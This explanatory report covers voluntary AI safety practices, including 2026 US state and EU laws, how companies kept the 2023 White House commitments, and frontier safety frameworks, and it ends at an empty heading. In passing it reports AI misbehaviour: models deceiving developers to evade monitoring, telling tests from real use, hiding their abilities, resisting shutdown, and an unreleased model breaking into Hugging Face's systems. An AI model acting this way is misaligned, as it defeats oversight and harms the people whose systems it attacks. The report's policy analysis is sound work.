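# Which voluntary AI safety practices are worth doing while no binding rules apply

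## What voluntary safety work is, and how to judge whether it is worth doing

Voluntary AI safety work is work that no law requires and that reduces the risks of advanced AI or helps other people see them. A company does such work when it publishes the conditions under which it would hold back a model, lets outsiders test an unreleased model, or tells its rivals about an accident. The risks are severe because AI models may help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and may act in ways that the people running them can't control. Governments have written few binding rules about them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, found that most efforts to manage these risks remained voluntary.

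If AI development is neither paused nor comprehensively regulated soon, companies and governments will have to choose which voluntary practices to put first, because staff, money and political attention are scarce. To choose, they first need to know what the law already requires, which has changed a good deal since 2025.

### Who does the work, and what it consists of

Most voluntary safety work falls to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law requires a company to make. Outside evaluators are independent organizations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. An embedded evaluator does the same job from inside the company, with access close to an employee's. Governments can take part without legislating.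 Britain runs an AI Security Institute that tests models, and the White House has twice gathered companies to sign commitments. Employees contribute by raising objections inside the company or taking them to the authorities.

The best-known practice is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. Frameworks usually include capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards, such as misuse filters, access limits, and security. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025.

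A developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, to find out whether the model has reached a threshold. It then reports the results in a system card, a document on testing and safety released with the model. Some companies call this a model card. Anthropic also periodically publishes a Risk Report, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models and explains its reasons for proceeding. In outside testing, an independent evaluator runs some of the tests or checks the developer's own.

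Incident reporting means telling a government, other developers or the public about events in which an AI system caused harm or broke through a safety control. Some schemes also cover near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. People are more willing to report when they have a safe harbour, a promise that nobody will punish them for what they report in good faith. Security work protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model. Delay means postponing training or release, usually to leave time for some of the other work.

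### Which rules bind in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. At the end of September, Duball (2026) reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was at an impasse and that President Trump still opposed legislation. The commitments came with no announced enforcement mechanism. The federal government has also actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

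Three states have nonetheless passed laws, one of which is in force. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish a short transparency report with each release, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the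 state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Their transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part.

Under the act, harm counts as catastrophic only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Its definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model qualifies only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can qualify without hurting anyone, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators narrowed some of these categories to cases of actual harm while the bill was in progress. As a result,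 an OpenAI incident fell outside the law within a year, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not bind anyone yet. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will handle rulemaking. Large developers will have to implement, publish and adhere to frameworks, according to another law firm, Davis Polk. The revenue threshold matches California's. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the earlier version allowed, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely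 with California*.

Illinois has gone further with an act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to make developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements do not apply until 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which gives those dates, also argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard. That may prove right, since the laws resemble one another and the companies operate everywhere, but in December 2026 only California's standard is in force.

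The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models. Providers must also act on risks that include cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

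A code of practice accompanies the Act, and its Safety and Security chapter describes concrete ways for those providers to comply. Signing the code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show its compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The EU also requires serious incidents to be reported, but how far that duty extends depends on a single definition whose scope is uncertain, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident or make developers routinely share the lessons with one another, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) points out.

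Much safety work therefore remains voluntary. No US law in force requires a developer to allow outside testing, report near misses, reach a particular level of security, or withhold a model that does badly in its evaluations.

### How a law can enforce a company's own promises

Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own framework risked bad publicity and angry staff, but few other certain consequences. The act requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, and failure to comply with the framework is itself a violation.

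Suppose a company promises in its published framework that an outside evaluator will test every model that crosses the company's threshold for biological risk. California does not require that test, but because the company published the promise, the state's Attorney General can sue if it releases such a model without the test. Only the Attorney General can bring that suit. If the company also claims in its transparency report that the test took place, that false statement is a further violation, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

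The company still decides what to promise. The act requires a developer to describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations, the use of third parties and the security of unreleased weights, but sets no minimum for how good the approach must be. It also doesn't ban companies from weakening their frameworks, though a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* observes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

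The act's penalties may be a weak deterrent. The maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the framework rules cover, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The Attorney General also has to learn of the breach. The act protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report one, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but it gives the state no right to inspect a company or test its models. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) support the law's approach of letting companies design their practices while government checks their claims, but they write that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

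Enforcement could also make the promises weaker. A lawyer who reviews a framework under such a law has a reason to remove numbers and deadlines, and to change "will" to "may". Companies' revisions since January 2026 could show whether they are responding this way.

### Five tests for a practice

A practice can sound admirable and still be a poor use of effort. Five questions help to sort them.

1. **Does it reduce harm directly, or give others information they can act on?** Good security makes theft of a model less likely whether or not anyone hears about it. A system card prevents nothing by itself, so its value depends on what regulators, customers and researchers can do once they have read it.
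2. **Can one company do it alone?** A developer can secure its servers without asking anybody. A long delay is harder to carry alone, since competitors may simply move ahead.
3. **Can outsiders tell whether the company did it?** A published report leaves a dated document. Internal controls leave little public trace, partly for the good reason that details would help attackers.
4. **Does it survive when it becomes costly?** Most promises are easy to keep in a quiet month. The revealing moment comes when a rival has just released a stronger model, or when a bad test result would postpone a launch.
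5. **What does it cost?** The price may be money, staff time, a later release, exposure of trade secrets or legal risk. A modest benefit can still justify a practice that costs almost nothing.

The earlier example, a promise of outside testing for biological risk, might give the evaluator two weeks with each model before release. The testing produces information, which makes people safer only if someone acts on it, for example by adding a filter or delaying the launch. A company can arrange the testing without its rivals' consent. Outsiders can confirm that it happened if the evaluator is free to publish, but they have to take the developer's word if a confidentiality agreement forbids that. The promise becomes harder to keep when a competitor announces a launch date and the developer is tempted to cut the two weeks to five days. The evaluator's fee is probably a small part of the burden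 on the developer, which also gives up release time, diverts engineers to support the testers, and accepts some risk that details of an unreleased model will leak.

### Adherence, quality and effect

Suppose the company in this example gives the evaluator the full two weeks every time. That shows adherence, meaning the company did what it promised, but the promise itself may not have been a good one. Two weeks may be too short for the work, or the evaluator may see only a version of the model with its misuse filters switched on, and so learn little about what a determined attacker could get out of it. Even a well-designed test, faithfully carried out, may not reduce the risk. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape detection before release.

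A developer may also break a promise without doing harm, because the model in question was too weak to be dangerous, while another may run excellent security without having promised anything. A scorecard of kept promises would rank both wrongly and reward companies for promising little. SB 53 has the same limitation, since it punishes a company for breaking its framework but has no penalty for a framework that requires too little.

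Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Adherence is the easiest to check, at least for specific promises, because an outsider can compare the text of a commitment with a release date or a published report. Quality requires expert judgement about the danger and what would reduce it. Effect on risk is the hardest to establish, because catastrophes are rare and nobody can observe what would have happened without the practice. Careful companies may also keep more promises and have fewer accidents, even if the promises didn't prevent any accidents.

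Often the best available evidence that a practice has an effect is a decision that it changed. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The testing changed what those companies released, but nobody can count how many attacks, if any, the extra safeguards have prevented.

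## The 2023 White House commitments and how far companies kept them

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary promises to President Biden's administration about safety, security and public trust. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. These were leading AI companies' first major commitments to a government. Researchers later scored every signatory on every promise, so there is unusually good evidence of how well the companies kept them.

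### What the companies promised

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed last, judging by the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

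The original text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), committed companies to:

1. Red-team their models, which means having people attack a model or try to draw dangerous behaviour out of it. Staff and independent experts would both take part, and the tests would cover weapons, cyberattack, the use of tools, self-replication and societal risks such as bias.
2. Share information with governments and one another about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
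3. Protect unreleased model weights by storing them securely, limiting who can reach them, and running a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who plans to steal them.
4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks.
6. Publish reports on the abilities, limits, proper uses and safety tests of significant new models.
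7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, this wording required very little testing from a signatory whose models stayed behind the leading ones. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

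The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The text doesn't say which jurisdiction's regulations would count, so it is unclear whether California's SB 53, which covers some of the same issues, has ended any of the commitments. The White House also didn't set up a way to check whether the companies were keeping them. Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

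### Turning eight promises into 30 indicators

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out to check all 16 signatories. The promises were worded too loosely to grade directly, so the researchers took 30 phrases from the text and turned each into an indicator, a yes-or-no question about the company. They drew two indicators from the promise to reward outside reports and seven from the promise of public reports.

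They also wrote criteria for giving a "yes". For external red-teaming, for example, a company had to describe an organised exercise and what the outside experts did in it. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, did not count.

Wang and colleagues counted only evidence that a company had itself published by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis so that companies would control their own scores. They collected blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies by hand, then used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for anything they had missed. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI or Llama 3.3 for Meta, whether or not it was powerful enough to fall under the July wording. Some zeros may therefore not be breaches.

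Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators required 480 judgements. Two of the four researchers made each judgement independently, giving a source and a quotation, and they agreed on 363 (75.6 percent). Two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time, so this agreement is weaker than it sounds. All four researchers discussed the remaining cases and settled on a score. They blamed much of the disagreement on the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

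A company's total score is the share of the 30 indicators it satisfied. Public reporting therefore counts more than twice as much as model security, which has three indicators. A company could fail all three and still score 90 percent.

### The results

OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic scored 80.0 percent, Google 76.7 and Microsoft 73.3, followed by Amazon and Meta at 66.7. IBM scored 53.3 percent, Nvidia and Salesforce 50.0, and Cohere 43.4. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI all scored 36.7 percent. Apple was last with 13.3 percent, or four points, which it earned by joining a government consortium on AI safety, reporting what its models could do, and publishing research on safety and on privacy.

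The average was 53.3 percent, according to the results section of the peer-reviewed paper by Wang and colleagues. Other figures differ slightly, but not enough to matter. The paper's abstract gives 54 percent, the journal's web page gives 52, and the abstract of a longer version gives 53.

The longer version, in which Wang and colleagues give a reason for every score, also breaks the results down by commitment.

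| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outside reports | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% (23% with Palantir's automatic points) |

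The score for watermarking is inflated because eight of the companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, and Wang and colleagues automatically gave each of them all four points. The eight companies that did have such models averaged 83.9 percent, so watermarking is still the promise with the best record, though Apple scored zero on it.

Security has two average scores because of a similar choice about how to score Palantir. As far as the researchers knew, Palantir did not develop frontier models, so it had no such model weights to protect. The longer version of the paper gives it full marks for protecting weights, which produces an average of 22.9 percent, with ten companies scoring zero. The abstract's figures, an average of 17 percent with eleven companies scoring zero, come from giving Palantir no marks. Giving it full marks also raises its own total from 37 to 47 percent.

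Companies did worst on security, whichever way one counts Palantir. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each satisfied two of the three security indicators, while Amazon and Google each satisfied one. Every other developer, including Meta, scored zero.

The average score for information sharing combines very different results. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to a forum, because all had joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

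### How a company scores zero

The indicator on insider threats comes from the promise to protect model weights. To meet it, a company had to show that it ran an insider-threat detection programme for its own models or AI services.

Anthropic was the only developer to pass, because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had an insider threat detection programme. Wang and colleagues found no relevant evidence for Adobe or Apple. Meta had written that it intended to introduce insider threat detection but gave no evidence that it had done so. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce all sell security services of this kind, but none clearly stated that it used them to protect its own models, so all three scored zero.

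A company that has never thought about insider threats would score zero. So would a company that logs every access to its weights and investigates anything unusual, but doesn't disclose this because its security staff prefer not to tell a potential thief what they monitor. Readers couldn't tell from the results which company had these protections.

Wang and colleagues gave Amazon no point for external red-teaming, saying they had found no relevant evidence, although they recorded under adversarial testing that Amazon had mentioned external red teams without giving results. A month after the cut-off, Schrantz (2025) wrote on Amazon's behalf to the Brennan Center for Justice that the company had worked with other firms on red-teaming methods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If that work took place before the cut-off, the zero reflects what Amazon chose to publish and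 how strictly the researchers read it.

The scores can also be too high. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, although the commitment covered all major releases of in-scope models. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming because of its o1 system card and its network of outside experts. Yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through internal testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, in a week. A yes-or-no indicator doesn't measure such differences in quality.

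The average of 53.3 percent is therefore best understood as the share of indicators for which a diligent outsider could find the company's own evidence, plus some points given by default, rather than as an estimate of how many promises the companies kept. Later scorings of company transparency have much the same problem when they rely on what companies disclose.

The scores also can't show that the commitments changed anything. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies as they were before July 2023, and some of the work they credited is older than the commitments. Meta earned points for a climate project and a free course that it had described in 2022, and Salesforce earned one for joining a child-protection task force, based on a 2019 document. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* says that many of the commitments concerned things the companies were likely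 to work on anyway.

### What to make of the security score

Companies have the best excuse for silence when it comes to security, so the 17 percent score is a poor measure of how well they protected their model weights. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing everything about security would undermine it, but they also required evidence specific to model weights. Cohere stated that it limited access to its cloud infrastructure to employees who needed it, and scored zero because the statement was about infrastructure rather than weights.

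But this only partly excuses the companies' silence. For each of the three indicators, at least one company disclosed enough to satisfy it, apparently without thinking the disclosure dangerous. Confirming that an insider threat programme exists gives a thief almost no help. Most signatories didn't publish even that much, so outsiders have no basis for trusting them on this commitment. Some may have had excellent security at the end of 2024, but the public record doesn't show whether they did.

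The promise also mattered more for companies that keep their weights private. It covered unreleased weights, and Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so a theft before release would mostly have given the thief a head start. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their leading models without releasing the weights, so for them a theft would be a lasting loss.

### Specific and vague promises

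In several cases, companies did worse on specific promises than on vague ones. The White House listed the risks that red-teaming should cover, and only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had covered them all. But twelve companies got the point for "advancing AI safety research" and eleven for "protecting children", phrases broad enough to include a great many activities.

Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A high score on a vague promise is therefore weak evidence of how a company behaves, and the researchers question whether commitments this general are meaningful.

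Factors other than vagueness also influenced the scores. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. None satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, partly because the criteria were demanding. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but it did not count because its description mentioned understanding AI's capabilities and not its nature, limits and impact.

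Specific wording gives outsiders a question that a company has to answer. Because the White House had named self-replication, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman could object in 2024 that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. When Transformer asked Meta about this, a spokesperson conceded that the company didn't test for self-replication specifically, but argued that its tests of autonomous cyber capabilities covered a possible precursor. Wang and colleagues later marked both companies down for the same gap.

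The promise of bounties was less clear. Stein-Perlman observed that a company could exclude many problems with its models from a bounty and still arguably comply, and he criticised OpenAI's programme for leaving such problems out. Wang and colleagues awarded OpenAI both points for bounties, one of them for extending its programme to model issues. The programme may have changed between the two assessments, but Wang and colleagues cite an OpenAI document from 2023. It seems more likely that they and Stein-Perlman interpreted the promise differently, and the White House text doesn't settle who was right.

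### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. Apple, which signed only five months before the cut-off, scored far below both averages. A two-month head start can hardly explain the gap between the July and September groups, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better.

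Inflection signed in July but scored 36.7 percent, below the average for companies that signed in September. The other six July signatories took the top six places, with an average of 74.4 percent. All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. The ten companies outside the forum averaged 40.7 percent.

Membership earned points because the researchers accepted it as evidence for two indicators on information sharing, but those indicators are together worth less than 7 percentage points, and the gap is about 34. A more plausible explanation is that the members were mostly large companies working at or near the frontier, with safety staff, published research and a reason to show both. The commitments described what such companies already did, or at least already wrote about. Several of the promises had little to do with the main business of companies such as Scale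 AI, which labels data, or Adobe, which makes software.

### After the change of administration

Donald Trump promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and did so after winning the November 2024 presidential election. Nobody formally cancelled the voluntary commitments, so each company had to decide whether they still applied.

Before the inauguration, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments. Only three gave a clear answer. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about responsible AI or working with the new administration, and IBM also argued against mandatory third-party audits. FedScoop quoted no answer from the other seven. None of the companies announced that it was abandoning the commitments.

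The Brennan Center's request drew fuller replies from at least two of them. A week after Trump took office, Schrantz wrote that Amazon continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments". Google had replied a few days before the inauguration, addressing the promises one at a time. On weight security, it said that it kept its models within its own infrastructure, applied its own security framework to them and had central security teams. It did not mention insider threats or say who could access the weights. Even when asked directly, the companies did not provide the facts needed to settle two of the three security indicators.

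In early 2025, the watchdog group the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Later that year, Wang and colleagues' study presented Anthropic's page for tracking its commitments as an example for the industry. Anthropic still maintains such a page, last updated in July 2026. Its sections on risk assessment, cybersecurity and public reporting match the company's practices to several international pledges but not to the White House commitments, though Anthropic may be doing everything it promised in 2023. The Trump administration did not obtain its own set of commitments until September 2026.

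### What the researchers recommend

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a precise goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Commitments should also be tailored to each company or its role in the industry, so that companies without model weights don't promise to protect them. The White House took this approach in 2024, when it obtained different commitments from Meta and Microsoft on image-based sexual abuse because they run different platforms.

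Their last recommendation is that companies report publicly on what they have done, for instance six months after signing, and explain what they changed because of the commitment. This would take little effort, and companies could no longer use the excuse that nobody had asked. It would also help show whether the promises changed companies' behaviour, which the scores leave open.

A company may judge its own compliance more generously than an outsider would, though. Salesforce published a report on the 2023 commitments and counted its bug bounty towards the promise to encourage outside reports of vulnerabilities, but Wang and colleagues gave it no credit because Salesforce hadn't specified that the bounty covered its AI systems. For security, it would be better for an independent assessor to inspect the controls in confidence and publish only whether they exist and work. The 2023 commitments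 included independent experts in red-teaming but didn't provide for this kind of security inspection.

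## The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks companies published

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to decide in advance when a model would be too dangerous to release. The White House commitments of 2023 had not included this promise. The UK Government, which co-hosted the summit, called it a world first for the signatories to include Chinese, Middle Eastern and European companies as well as American ones.

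Under the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how the company would assess its models against those thresholds, and describe what would happen if safeguards fell short. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. Governments let the companies choose their own thresholds and set no penalty for missing the deadline.

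### Who published

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counted thirteen more companies that intended to publish theirs by February 2025. The coding company Magic and the South Korean internet company Naver published during 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi company G42 followed around the time of the Paris summit. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by then and published the final version in August 2025.

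METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated in December 2025, lists twelve companies that have published one, made up of those eleven and the chipmaker Nvidia. By then, four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories, so twelve of twenty had published.

Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, are harder to classify. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR doesn't include either in its twelve. The same six companies were still missing when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) revised *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier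 Safety Frameworks* in 2026, so twelve of twenty is the best available figure for this year.

That figure now matters less for the largest American developers, because California requires a framework from them whether or not they signed the Seoul commitments. The gap is wider in China. Zhipu AI, Minimax and 01.AI signed but haven't published a framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have done neither.

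### From threat model to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how the parts of a framework fit together. It starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. That threshold is far higher than the one for a catastrophe in California's SB 53.

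OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it can identify a plausible path to severe harm and measure the ability involved. The harm must also have been impossible with the tools of 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI puts other dangers, such as a model that copies itself and resists shutdown, in a second group for further study, with looser requirements.

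The thresholds follow from the threat model. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

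Evaluations must then determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test would make it look safer than it is. If a model may be hiding its abilities, OpenAI must find a test that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

A High rating requires OpenAI to secure the model during development and protect it against misuse before release. If the rating is for cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, did not specify those safeguards and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them.

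OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision.

### The first Critical model

OpenAI had to apply the top tier in the summer of 2026, when early evidence suggested that its Astra model might reach Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. Two days later, OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations, with access for paying customers due within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

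Before the release, OpenAI paused some training and trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. It also added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring of the model's internal activity added about 20 percent to computing costs. OpenAI tied these expensive measures partly to a threshold it had published more than a year earlier, which is fairly good evidence that a framework can change what a company does.

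This example isn't conclusive, because the framework was only one of two reasons OpenAI gave. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites an incident in which one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI might have taken many of the same steps after that incident without any framework. A clearer example may be June 2025, when OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and wider testing as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

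The Astra release also exposed a weakness in the framework. Version 2 had left the Critical standard blank, so OpenAI had to decide which safeguards were sufficient when the product was already finished or nearly finished. Outsiders could confirm that the company restricted access, but they had no earlier standard to judge the safeguards by. Zach Stein-Perlman had raised a similar problem in April 2025 in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He objected that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so the document wasn't much of a commitment.

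OpenAI itself concluded in August 2026 that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, and said it would rewrite it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, offers initial guidelines for structured arguments that a training run is safe. OpenAI had released Astra more than three weeks earlier and was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines.

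### Other ways to draw the line

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI follow the same basic sequence but make different choices within it. The table compares the versions of their frameworks that METR and Stelling et al. examined.

| Company | Main risks covered | Basis of the threshold | If safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | What the model can do | Halts development at Critical until it has specified safeguards |
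| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | For misuse, extra expected harm on a severe scale | Has conditions for halting, but with weaker commitments |
| Meta | Cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons | Whether the model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe | Stops development at the critical level |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | For misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | "May" temporarily shut down the system |

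OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern the model's abilities, while Google DeepMind's threshold concerns the additional harm that those abilities are likely to cause. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compare the two in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

They estimate the harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracting the harm that would have happened without AI. Suppose criminals without AI make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for an expected harm of $20 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, expected harm rises to $45 million, so the model adds $25 million.

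Anterola and colleagues then adjust the result for how the company releases the model. If limiting access to vetted customers cut the exposure to a fifth, the added harm would fall to $5 million, even though the model's abilities would be the same. Whether a model crosses a harm-based threshold can therefore depend on the release plan. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm, but it also gives the company more assumptions to choose.

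Nobody can yet calculate these figures with much confidence. Anterola and colleagues describe their own cyber inputs as illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological risk too thin to support a numerical threshold. An outsider would struggle to establish whether Google DeepMind had crossed its biological threshold. OpenAI's cyber thresholds are easier to test, though terms such as "reasonably hardened" are open to interpretation.

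Meta works backwards from catastrophic outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in to a corporate network that is fully updated and follows best practice. It lists the scenarios that could produce each outcome and the abilities a model would need. xAI also maps a path to harm, naming five steps in the development of a biological or chemical weapon. Stelling and colleagues consider this the best risk model published in any of the frameworks. Yet xAI's framework scored zero for describing how it would secure its models, because the company wrote only that it had implemented "appropriate information security standards".

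### How the frameworks compare

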